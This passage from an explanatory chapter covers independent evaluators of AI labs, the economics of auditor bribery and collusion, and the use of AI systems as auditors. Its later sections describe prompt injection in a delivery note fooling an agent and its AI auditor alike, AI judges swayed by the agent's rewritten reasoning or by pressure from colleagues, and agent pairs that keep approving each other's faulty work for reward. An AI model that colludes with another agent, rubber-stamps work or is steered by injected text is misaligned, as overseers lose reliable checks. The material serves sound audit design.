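Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

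On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* described three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
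| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| 3, METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to level 2 |

METR has six people at Anthropic. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. METR funds its own work, so it is in a much stronger position than an evaluator at the first level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, more access and freedom to publish after its current review. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

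Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that regulators send examiners to banks, while Anthropic picked METR and Accenture itself.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo had already published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo's team of six at OpenAI has four months to test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

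The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

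Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. Goodfire will also use its own software to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, so it could be assessing models that it helped to fix.

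A company can also control an audit by limiting the auditor's time. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to evaluate it in five business days and got four, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

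Parties that deal with an automated agent may be able to bargain harder. Two sawmills that supply most of an auctioneer's timber can threaten to sell elsewhere unless the auctioneer accepts their choice of auditor, timetable and publication rules. They should do this before they sign up, while the auctioneer is still trying to win their business.

### A checklist for judging independence

A reader can answer most of these questions from the auditor's contract and disclosures before reading the report. If the auditor refuses to answer them, the report deserves little more trust than the operator's claims.

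- **Who chose the auditor?** If the operator did, find out whether the other parties could object.
- **Did the operator commission any other audits?** Ask to see all of them, including any that it stopped early.
- **Who pays, and when did they fix the fee?** They should agree it before the work starts, and no part of it should depend on whether the agent passes.
- **Does the fee cover the work?** If the job takes 20 days at £600 a day, an auditor that charges £5,000 has either found another source of money or skipped some of the work.
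- **What else does the auditor sell to the parties?** Include its parent company. A £20,000 audit fee is easy to sacrifice for a £2 million consulting contract.
- **Did the auditor help to build or repair the agent?** If so, someone else should examine that part.
- **Who can dismiss the auditor or decide not to rehire it?** A fixed term that the operator cannot change is safer than a contract that it renews every year.
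- **Who chose the records, the interviewees and the timetable?** The report should list anything the auditor asked for and did not get.
- **Who could edit or delay the report?** The auditor should at least be free to say that the operator removed something important.
- **Has anyone back-checked the auditor's work?** Ask how many findings they repeated, who picked them and how many matched.

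## How collusion between the auditor and a party destroys the audit's value

An auditor's contract and fees can show that it has a reason to please the operator, but not whether the two have made a secret deal. Anyone who relies on a favourable report has to allow for that possibility.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 70% of agents follow their conduct rule. An honest auditor passes 95% of the compliant agents and, because it misses some breaches, 10% of the violators. Out of 1,000 agents, 665 compliant agents (700 × 0.95) and 30 violators (300 × 0.10) pass. A customer who sees a pass can therefore be 95.7% confident (665 / 695) that the agent complies.

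If the auditor may have sold out, and a corrupt auditor passes everyone, the figures change as follows:

| Chance that the auditor is corrupt | Compliant agents that pass | Violators that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |
| 10% | 668.5 | 57 | 92.1% |
| 50% | 682.5 | 165 | 80.5% |
| Certain | 700 | 300 | 70% |

In the last row, the customer knows no more than before the audit. If the corrupt auditor tests compliant agents as usual but passes every violator, 665 compliant agents and 300 violators pass, and the customer's confidence that a passing agent is compliant can even fall slightly, to 68.9%.

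Better tests do little to make up for collusion. If there is a 50% chance that the auditor is corrupt, perfect tests would raise confidence only from 80.5% to 82.4%. Removing the corruption and keeping the imperfect tests would raise it to 95.7%.

Doubt about the auditor also costs honest operators money. Suppose a customer would lose £10,000 by dealing with a violator and asks for a discount to cover the risk. Without an audit, the discount is £3,000. A pass reduces it to £432 if customers know that the auditor is honest, but only to £1,947 if they think there is an even chance that the auditor is corrupt. The pass is therefore worth £2,568 in the first case and £1,053 in the second. If the audit costs £2,000, an honest operator would do better without it in the second case.

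A fail remains reliable at a higher risk of corruption than a pass does. When the auditor is honest, 270 of the 305 agents that fail are violators, or 88.5%. If the auditor has a 50% chance of being corrupt, fewer agents fail, but the share of violators among them is the same. This holds only if corrupt auditors sell passes but don't invent breaches.

### Side deals

Economists first studied auditor collusion within firms. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and honest communication. In the 1986 version, an owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker, but the supervisor and worker can make a side contract that the owner doesn't see. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Under some conditions, the owner does no worse by paying the supervisor enough to make every such deal unattractive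 than by allowing the deals. The threat of collusion is still expensive, because the owner has to make these payments even if nobody offers a bribe.

The auditor and a party can also collude before the inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport its findings from paying it not to look. An auditor that never opens the file of large orders can truthfully write that it found no breach. A back-check therefore has to cover what the auditor should have examined as well as what it recorded.

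Bribes weaken deterrence but don't remove it. Polinsky and Shavell point out in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that an offender pays less in bribes than it would in penalties. In the earlier inspection example, a £200,000 penalty and a 6.25% inspection rate were just enough to deter a £10,000 breach. If the auditor will stay quiet for £100,000, the operator's expected cost falls from £10,000 to £5,000, so it cheats. Any risk of punishment for bribery raises that cost again, so Polinsky and Shavell think fighting corruption can be worthwhile even when some will continue.

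### The no-bribe condition

Let S be what the operator loses if the auditor reports a breach, R the auditor's reward for reporting it, q the probability of a back-check, and L what the auditor loses if a back-check exposes a false pass. The operator will pay at most S for a false pass. An auditor who sells one gives up R and expects to lose q × L, so the two cannot agree on a price if

R + q × L > S.

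With a stake of £50,000, a loss of £400,000 and no reward, the scheme has to back-check just over 12.5% of audits (50,000 / 400,000). A reward of £20,000 lowers this to 7.5% (30,000 / 400,000).

The 12.5% rate is slightly higher than necessary, because a back-check that exposed a false pass would also cost the operator the £50,000 it had bribed the auditor to save. Including that loss lowers the rate to 11.1%. If back-checks expose only 80% of false passes, the rate is 15.6% without counting the operator's loss. A small audit firm with only £100,000 to lose would need back-checks on half its work.

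Honest auditors bear some of the cost. In the example, an honest auditor that misses 10% of breaches will wrongly pass 3% of all agents. With back-checks on 12.5% of audits, it expects to lose 0.03 × 0.125 × £400,000 = £1,500 per audit. Its fee has to cover this loss unless the back-checkers can distinguish mistakes from bribery, perhaps by examining the auditor's working papers or looking for a run of similar errors.

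The condition also complicates the usual advice to combine rare inspections with large penalties. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. They find that a harsher punishment for the manager increases the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Even with unlimited punishments and free audits, the shareholders do not want maximum deterrence.

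The table applies this to 1,000 actions by an operator that could gain £10,000 from each breach. The auditor detects 80% of the breaches it inspects and has £400,000 to lose.

| Penalty for a breach | Inspections needed | Share to back-check | Back-checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 250 | 12.5% | 31 |
| £200,000 | 62.5 | 50% | 31 |
| £400,000 | 31 | 100% | 31 |

A larger penalty lets the scheme carry out fewer inspections, but it doesn't reduce the number of back-checks needed, because the bribe grows as fast as the number of inspections shrinks. If the penalty is above £400,000, the operator can offer the auditor more than the auditor stands to lose, even if the scheme repeats every audit. The scheme would then have to offer a reward or find auditors with more to lose.

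Kofman and Lawarrée also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract can use the internal auditor regularly and the external one at random. This arrangement suits a firm whose own compliance staff check its agent every day, provided the firm can find an external auditor who will not collude.

### Rewards for finding breaches

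In the example, the £20,000 reward costs more than it saves. An honest auditor fails 30.5% of agents, so rewards cost an average of £6,100 per audit. They reduce the back-check rate by five percentage points, which saves only £500 per audit if each back-check costs £10,000. The reward would be worth paying only if a back-check cost more than £122,000, or if penalties from violators funded it.

It also gives the auditor a reason to invent breaches. If the scheme back-checks only passes, a false adverse finding earns the auditor £20,000 at no risk. The auditor can then demand, say, £30,000 for an honest report from an honest operator who stands to lose £50,000. The threat is believable because the auditor profits by carrying it out. If the scheme also back-checks 7.5% of fails, and being caught inventing a breach costs the auditor £400,000, carrying out the threat still earns £20,000 but brings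 an expected loss of £30,000.

The scheme can rely partly on appeals to catch invented breaches, because an honest operator who fails will ask for a second examination. But an operator who has bought a pass will never complain, so the scheme has to look for false passes itself.

Rewards can also discourage auditors from doing good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a government that wants auditors of AI companies to invest in better tests but cannot see which ones do. Good auditing costs one unit more than a sham audit, and the government can pay each auditor up to 1.2 units. If it pays only for breaches caught, good auditors earn nothing, because companies behave well whenever they see a good auditor, leaving no breaches to find. Good auditors end up one unit worse off than sham auditors, so auditors stop investing and companies return to cheating.

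Bova and colleagues do better by paying every auditor 1.2 units and taking the money back if the auditor missed a breach. The good auditor then keeps 0.2 units after its costs, while the sham auditor loses the payment because its clients cheat. But the government has to discover the missed breaches for itself. If companies cheat no matter who audits them, even the good auditor loses most of its payments and ends up about 0.57 units worse off than the sham auditor. A market that starts out full of violators may therefore need larger payments.

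### When tolerating bribery is cheaper

*On optimality of allowing collusion* (1991), by Kofman and Lawarrée, raised the possibility that preventing collusion can cost more than it saves. They later linked this to uncertainty about which auditors are corruptible.

Suppose a scheme commissions 100 audits. Thirty agents are violators, and honest auditors would catch 27 of them and recover £50,000 from each for the injured parties. If one auditor in ten takes bribes, the parties lose about 2.7 recoveries, worth £135,000. Back-checking 12.5% of audits at £10,000 each would cost £125,000, slightly less than the loss it prevents. If only one auditor in twenty is corrupt, the loss is £67,500, and the parties would save money by tolerating the corruption. Matching the bribe with a £50,000 reward would be worse than either option, because it would pay the auditors everything the parties recovered.

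This calculation leaves out deterrence and the value honest operators get from passing an audit. It also assumes that the share of corrupt auditors stays the same after operators learn that nobody is checking.

*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) gives a different reason for tolerating bribes. In its model, a supervisor may find proof that a worker made an effort, proof that he shirked, or nothing conclusive. The supervisor can hide proof on his own but needs the worker's help to forge it.

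An operator whose certificate is worth £50,000 will try to buy a forged pass from the auditor if the result is inconclusive. To stop this, the scheme could pay the auditor £50,000 for reporting an inconclusive result. But an auditor with proof that an honest operator complied could then hide it and collect the £50,000, or threaten to do so. The scheme could instead give certificates for inconclusive results. Operators would then have no reason to buy a forged pass, but violators would also get certificates whenever the auditor finds nothing.

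Khalil and colleagues find that allowing the bribe can be better than preventing it, unless the worker has all the bargaining power. If the operator and the auditor split the £50,000 equally, an operator with an inconclusive result keeps £25,000, while one with proof of compliance keeps the full £50,000, so the bribe acts as a partial penalty. Extortion has the opposite effect because it takes money from operators who have complied, and they never find it worth allowing.

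This reasoning suits an employer who wants effort and knows that some reports are false, but it suits a certificate much less well, because customers would be relying on forged proof. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) conclude that society should wipe out corruption even among inspectors who monitor factory pollution. The hope of a bribe can encourage an inspector to look for violations, but they find it an inefficient incentive. They also warn that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution, presumably because an inspector who can no longer profit from a discovery has less reason to look. A scheme that punishes bribery should therefore also pay for, and check, the auditor's effort.

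### What rivals add

In most of these models, only one party has a reason to bribe the auditor. When rivals share a market, a bribe may come from someone besides the audited operator and may be for something other than a passing result.

Suppose sawmills A and B each use their own bargaining agent, and B would earn an extra £80,000 if A's agent lost its certificate for six months. B could pay the auditor to fail A's agent. To deter this, the scheme has to back-check at least 20% of fails (80,000 / 400,000). A £20,000 reward for adverse findings makes a false pass harder to buy, but an auditor who sells a false fail collects the reward on top of B's money, so the scheme then has to back-check at least 25% of fails.

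The auditor can also sell one party's secrets to the other. In the earlier timber dispute, knowing A's lowest price of £78 would have saved the builder £1,500 on one order, or £60,000 over 40 such orders. A back-check would not detect the leak, because the auditor's report on A can still be accurate. The best protection is to limit what the auditor sees. A scheme could also run an occasional mock audit with a false lowest price, such as £76, and watch whether the builder's agent starts to hold out for exactly that price.

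Rivals who want to keep prices high may also find an auditor useful for checking that neither undercuts the other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that a stable cartel needs a way to detect members who cheat and a credible way to punish them. Imagine two websites that both advertise phone cases at £10 but can send customers secret discount codes. Neither can tell whether the other is undercutting it. An audit report showing that neither gave any discounts last quarter would reassure both, even if the auditor wrote it in good faith.

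Public statements can have a similar effect. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through announcements. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding intentions. An auditor of pricing agents should likewise report whether each agent kept its rule and leave out recent prices, discounts and plans.

Rivalry also helps the scheme, because a rival who loses from a false report has its own reason to expose it. If a bribe makes A lose its certificate, A doesn't need a reward to reveal the bribe. But A needs evidence, and the mills in the first example could not see the £4 that their shared auctioneer kept on each order.

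The scheme can easily let each mill check its own entries in the auditor's working file. If the auctioneer recorded mill B's offer of £85 as £81, B will notice the error. Neither mill learns anything about the other's prices from this check. The auditor must first publish a code that fixes the file's contents, so that it cannot show B a different version from the one it used.

Rivals may also lie about an honest auditor, for example to delay each other's certificates. If rival A complains, the scheme can keep rival B's certificate in force while it investigates, so that A gains nothing from the delay. The problem is harder when a lenient auditor suits every rival, as with two landlords who both profit from high rents. Tenants or a regulator then need enough access to complain.

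### Two auditors

A scheme can also make auditors watch each other. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) starts with two auditors who examine the same party and can both take bribes. If their reports differ, the one with evidence for its report is rewarded and the other is punished.

With £50,000 at stake, the party can offer each auditor at most £25,000. Suppose the reward is £30,000 and the punishment costs an auditor the equivalent of £40,000. The table lists the first auditor's payoff, then the second's.

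| | Second auditor tells the truth | Second auditor lies |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor tells the truth | £0, £0 | £30,000, −£15,000 |
| First auditor lies | −£15,000, £30,000 | £25,000, £25,000 |

Each auditor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The scheme pays no rewards if both auditors are honest, and it needs only a moderate punishment. But every audit costs twice as much, and two firms see the parties' secrets.

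Sending the second auditor only some of the time saves money but makes the audit depend on that auditor's honesty, which the 12.5% back-check rate assumed. If the second auditor also takes bribes, the first has no reason to fear being caught.

Suppose the scheme has a second auditor back-check 12.5% of passes, rewards an auditor with £45,000 for exposing a false pass, and does not tell auditors whether they are first or second. An auditor who expects everyone to take bribes knows that it has a one in nine chance of being second. Refusing the bribe is therefore worth £5,000 on average, and the party can offer each auditor £10,000 to take it. Raising the £400,000 penalty to £4 million makes no difference, because nobody pays it when every auditor takes the bribe. Always telling the second auditor its position doesn't help either. The party can pay that auditor slightly more than £45,000, and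 the first will accept very little because it expects the second to stay quiet.

Kofman and Lawarrée propose telling the second auditor only sometimes that another auditor has already passed the agent, and never letting the party know whether the second auditor has been told. For example, the scheme could back-check 25% of passes and tell half of the back-checkers about the earlier pass. An informed back-checker who finds a breach knows that it can collect £45,000 by reporting it.

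The first auditor now has a 12.5% chance of meeting an informed back-checker, and at these figures it would want a bribe of about £49,400. The party would pay no more than about £38,900, because it may also lose its £50,000. The party also can't afford to offer every auditor the £45,000 needed to silence an informed one, because back-checks on a quarter of passes would bring the average cost to £56,250.

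Kofman and Lawarrée do not claim that the result is general. They assume that auditors always discover the truth, cannot invent breaches without the party's help, and do not talk to each other. They also warn that collusion becomes more likely when the same people meet repeatedly. If only three firms can audit a complicated bargaining agent, they will soon be checking each other and may learn not to challenge each other's reports.

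Two auditors who may be corrupt are a weak substitute for one honest auditor, even if the two don't collude with each other. If each has an independent 50% chance of being corrupt, passes from both give 88.0% confidence, compared with 95.7% for a pass from a single auditor known to be honest.

### Observers, rotation and informers

Rivals can each name an observer to watch the audit. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar practice in construction, where independent "probity advisors" sit in on procurement meetings to look for side deals. An observer for A could watch the auditor draw the sample, run the tests and write up the results, and record an objection in the final report. B would then have to corrupt both the auditor and A's observer to hide a false finding against A.

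B might instead pay A to withdraw its observer. If the false finding earns B £80,000 and costs A £60,000, a payment of £70,000 leaves each £10,000 better off. Their customers may then face higher prices. Observers can also pass messages between rivals, so they should see the auditor's procedures and their own side's records, but not the other side's offers. The two mills would find it harder to jointly buy off a neutral observer appointed for the customers.

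Rotation limits how long a corrupt relationship can last. Suppose an agent either always complies or always cheats, and its auditor has a 50% chance of being permanently corrupt. Five passes in five years from that auditor still give only 80.5% confidence, the same as one pass. Five passes from five different auditors, each with an independent 50% chance of being corrupt, give 97.6%. At each handover, the new auditor can also check its predecessor's work by repeating some of it.

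The risk of collusion is highest at the end of an auditor's term, when the auditor has the least future profit to lose. If its £400,000 loss consists of four years' profit at £100,000 a year, it has only £100,000 to lose by its final year. The required back-check rate then rises from 12.5% to 50%, unless the scheme holds a deposit that it returns some years later. The operator can also delay the bribe, for example by hiring the auditor as a consultant after the term ends. An auditor that expects its successor to read its files may also decide not to examine its predecessor's files too closely.

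Whistleblower rewards make it more expensive to hide a false pass. Suppose four employees across the operator and the auditor know about one, and each could earn £15,000 by reporting it. Buying their silence would cost £60,000, more than the £50,000 that the false pass saves. If each employee expects to lose £10,000 through dismissal or a stalled career after reporting, they may accept £5,000 each to stay quiet, and the total falls to £20,000. Protecting them from retaliation therefore has the same effect as adding £10,000 to each reward. The operator can also tell fewer people, since the silence of two employees would cost only £30,000 even at £15,000 each.

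Leniency can turn the conspirators against each other. In a European cartel of truck manufacturers, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid a total of €2.93 billion, according to Idowu and colleagues. An audit scheme could offer similar leniency to the first side to report a bribe. Whoever reports should still have to return the gains, or an operator could buy a pass, profit from it for a year, then confess and keep the money. An operator that paid because the auditor threatened to invent a breach needs different treatment, because if the scheme punishes it for bribery, the auditor can use that punishment as a second threat.

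An auditor may also stay silent because it would lose other clients if it reported honestly. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to protect the first pricing agent that undercuts a collusive price. The platform promises to top up that agent's revenue only if the other agents cut their own prices to punish it. A similar scheme could replace the fees auditors lose if operators drop them after an adverse report.

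Idowu and colleagues also consider using AI agents as informers, and see several ways this could fail. An agent might file false reports against a competitor's agent, or two agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. An agent that has learned to keep prices high may not represent its behavior as collusion, and so would have nothing to confess. Operators can also easily reset or copy an agent to escape its record. Rewards and penalties should therefore go to the people and companies responsible for the agents, and whoever runs the scheme should respond to an agent's accusation by inspecting the records before acting against anyone.

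## Using AI systems as auditors

The auditor can itself be an AI system. An agent that bargains in plain English might write several messages for each of the sawmills' 10,000 orders, far more than a human team could affordably read. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on AI agents for the same reason.

AI auditors are also quick. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) used one to check the code behind 21 computer science papers. Each audit answered five broad questions, such as whether the code did what the paper described, and took between 20 and 85 minutes.

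The parties can erase an AI auditor after each audit, so it will not remember A's lowest price as a human reviewer would. Rowstron designed the auditor to run inside protected hardware, keep no memory between audits and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Forty such answers carry at most 80 bits of information, far too little to copy a program. They could still reveal a price, so the parties would have to agree on which questions to ask and how many.

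The prototype did not achieve full secrecy. Rowstron only emulated the protected hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to a Google model outside that hardware. A smaller model could run inside the hardware but would probably miss more.

The auditor was also inconsistent on matters of judgement. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers, it correctly found that none of the code matched them. But 18 of its answers to three other questions, such as whether the code was complete, also changed, even though the code was the same. The mills shouldn't rely on a single run for a borderline question.

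### Missing the same fault twice

Suppose the auctioneer runs on a language model, and a sentence in a delivery note from B tricks the model into accepting a late offer. The same sentence may also trick an auditor built on that model. Penalties for bribery don't prevent this, because the two systems haven't colluded. A back-check by another copy of the model would probably repeat the mistake.

The damage depends on r, the correlation between the two systems' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each system misses a share p of faults, the share that both miss is

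p² + r × p × (1 − p).

When p is 10%, both miss 1% of faults if r is 0, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1, in which case the audit adds nothing.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for shared blind spots is. Dong and Chen (2026) call them a conjecture in *CrossAudit*. They see stronger evidence that AI judges favour their own writing, although later studies attributed much of that preference to real differences in quality.

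### Grades for control and shared components

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have falsified it. They also grade the auditor by who controls it and what it shares with the agent.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting |
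| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same version of the model |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | At most a cloud provider; the model, its vendor and the tools differ |
| 3 | An auditor with enforceable access, which someone other than the operator appoints and pays | No AI component, and fixed programs make the essential checks on separately obtained data |

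If either side refuses to disclose its model and tools, the audit gets at most grade 1 for shared components.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the mills appoint and pay an outside firm with full rights of access (grade 3), and the firm reads records made inside attested hardware (grade 3). If its AI auditor has the same model, tools and hosting as the auctioneer (grade 0), the whole audit is grade 0, although the average would be 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that strength elsewhere cannot make up for a weak point, because an operator seeking an undeserved pass needs only one.

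### A procurement audit with assumed figures

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scheme to an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. The company's internal audit team checks this agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. They score this audit 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence.

Suppose the first agent misses 1,000 faults, such as duplicate invoices, and 90% of these misses have a shared cause. Those 900 faults also fool the second agent, which catches about 99 of the other 100. If an internal team reports 60% of what the audit catches, 59 faults are reported, or 5.9% of those the first agent missed. The audit finds nothing if an operator rewrites the logs or the two agents secretly coordinate, because under the model's assumptions only tamper-evident records would reveal either.

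Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 90%, the 60% and a 10% miss rate for each agent, and calculated the other figures from these. If the shared portion ranges from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The same assumptions give these results for three other audits, each for the type of fault it handles worst:

| Audit | Overall grade | Faults surfaced |
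|---|---|---|
| Outside firm, the agent's own model family, tamper-evident records | 0 | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, tamper-evident records | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team, several vendors' models plus fixed programs, attested records | 1 | 51.6% |

On these assumptions, a company gains much more by changing the auditor's model than by hiring an outsider that uses the same one. The table also shows a flaw in the weakest-link rule, since the grade 1 audit finds more faults than the grade 2 audit. A 2 for control and a 2 for shared components are on different scales and may not be equally good, so readers should ask for all three grades.

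### What extra auditors add

An operator might hope to solve the problem by using more AI auditors. If n auditors make errors with an average correlation of r between each pair, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions.

| Auditors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

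At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

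The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had the same individual error rates but independent errors, their majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

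Choosing different vendors helped very little. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Ghanem and Al-Bander may overstate the benefit of changing vendor, because the figure they assume for a different version of the same model implies a correlation of about 0.68. But Kohli had only two same-company pairs and no exact copies. Classifying sentences is also a much narrower task than auditing an agent, and the majority view of an ambiguous sentence may not be the right answer.

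Taiko Toeda of the Tokyo company MOBIUS replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations and raised two objections in a draft comment, which Ghanem and Al-Bander now report. The first concerns their assumption that auditors with the same components all miss certain faults. From the nine-judge result, they calculated that if each auditor misses 10% of faults, at least 4.6% of faults will get past all of them, however many similar auditors are used. Toeda replied that correlations between pairs of auditors cannot establish such a floor. If faults vary in difficulty instead, nine auditors with the same pairwise correlation might all miss only 0.94%. The 4.6% is therefore the highest floor that fits the data, and an experiment would need panels of at least three auditors to find the real one.

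Toeda also objects that they compared panels of similar auditors with an ideal pair that together misses only 1% of faults. In their own model, an agent and an auditor from another vendor together miss 4.91%.

The first objection also limits how a buyer can use the formula. The formula describes how much extra auditors improve an average, and it counts nine auditors as about two opinions whether the floor is 4.6% or zero. If any single objection triggers an investigation, a ninth auditor may still be worth paying for, though it will also add false alarms.

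### Auditors that believe the agent

An operator should be able to answer an auditor's objections, but an AI auditor may give the answer too much weight. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 test cases in which an agent had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. When the agent had no chance to reply, the auditor passed none of 25 cases. When the agent replied without new evidence, the auditor dropped its objection and passed the case 12% of the time, often with caveats.

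In one case, the auditor reversed its objection after the agent admitted that an AI model performed poorly for some small businesses and suggested disclosing this and running more tests later. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut such reversals from 12% to 4%. The blog also suggests a stricter rule, under which an objection stands until the agent supplies evidence that meets it or the auditor explains why the requirement does not apply. This was one blogger's experiment on deliberately borderline cases, so the 12% rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary audits would go wrong.

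*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges that read an agent's written reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning, while leaving the agent's actions unchanged, made the judges much more likely to pass failed work.

How AI agents respond to pressure also depends on who applies it. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), AI agents played a senior associate at an accounting firm. Each agent estimated an item in a client's accounts, and then someone told it, without new evidence, that the figure was too high or too low. In most of the 12 model settings, the agents resisted the client's finance chief but gave way to the firm's partner, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm. Adding a career incentive, which the agents described as a threat to their independence, made them less likely to change their estimates.

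An operator that wanted to sway such an auditor would therefore have more success posing as one of its colleagues than offering it a job. The auditing scheme should control who can message the auditor and verify the sender of each message. The cases had no correct answer, so Wang measured only whether the estimates changed.

An auditor can also adopt a mistaken conclusion when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with its own agent, and planted a fault at one of the first five steps. Every agent filed a report, and an AI auditor had to work out where the fault began. In 59.5% of runs of one version of the chain, no agent named the right step. In those runs, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time from the reports, but 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Guessing would have found it 20%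 of the time.

Arslan then deleted the line in each report where the agent named the step it suspected. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% when no agent had identified the right step, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% when at least one had. On these figures, deleting the line improves overall accuracy if all the agents are wrong in more than about 26% of cases. A second test, on software delivery, found a larger benefit and no clear drawback. In this version of the chain, giving the auditor the original documents worked better than either kind of report, whether or not an agent had named the right step.

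### When checkers get used to approving

AI systems that check each other repeatedly can also develop a lasting habit of approval. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's programming work. Agents were allowed to approve work only after seeing its full log, but the message channel was too small to carry the log. They could obey the rule only by rejecting the work, but approving it usually earned more reward.

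Cahyono saved 45 histories, 15 from each of three models, in which both agents had started to approve anyway, and resumed each history under different conditions:

- **The reward stopped.** Even after a notice told them so, pairs went on approving each other's work in 56%, 97% or 100% of rounds, depending on the model. Pairs that had never received a reward never did this.
- **A fresh agent replaced one partner.** Without the reward, the newcomer always refused, but the remaining agent still approved in 56–99% of its decisions. With the reward still running, mutual approval became established again in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.
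- **The agents lost their memory.** Erasing all of it, with the reward stopped, ended mutual approval in every history. Erasing only part of it often did not.
- **The full log fitted through the channel.** The agents then rejected almost all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

Replacing a lax AI auditor is not enough if the auditing scheme still rewards approval. Whoever runs the scheme should also check that the auditor can obtain the evidence its rule requires. Erasing the auditor's whole memory between audits is a sensible precaution, but a signed copy of the auditor's records should be saved first so that evidence of what went wrong isn't destroyed.

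The experiments covered one main kind of task, with a rule that nobody could follow, and included only pairs that had already begun to approve. The agents also remembered everything word for word, and systems that keep summaries may behave differently. Cahyono also tried two market settings but could not distinguish collusion from inertia in them. The results therefore do not show how often an AI auditor would come to collude with a pricing agent.

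### What to leave to a fixed program or a named person

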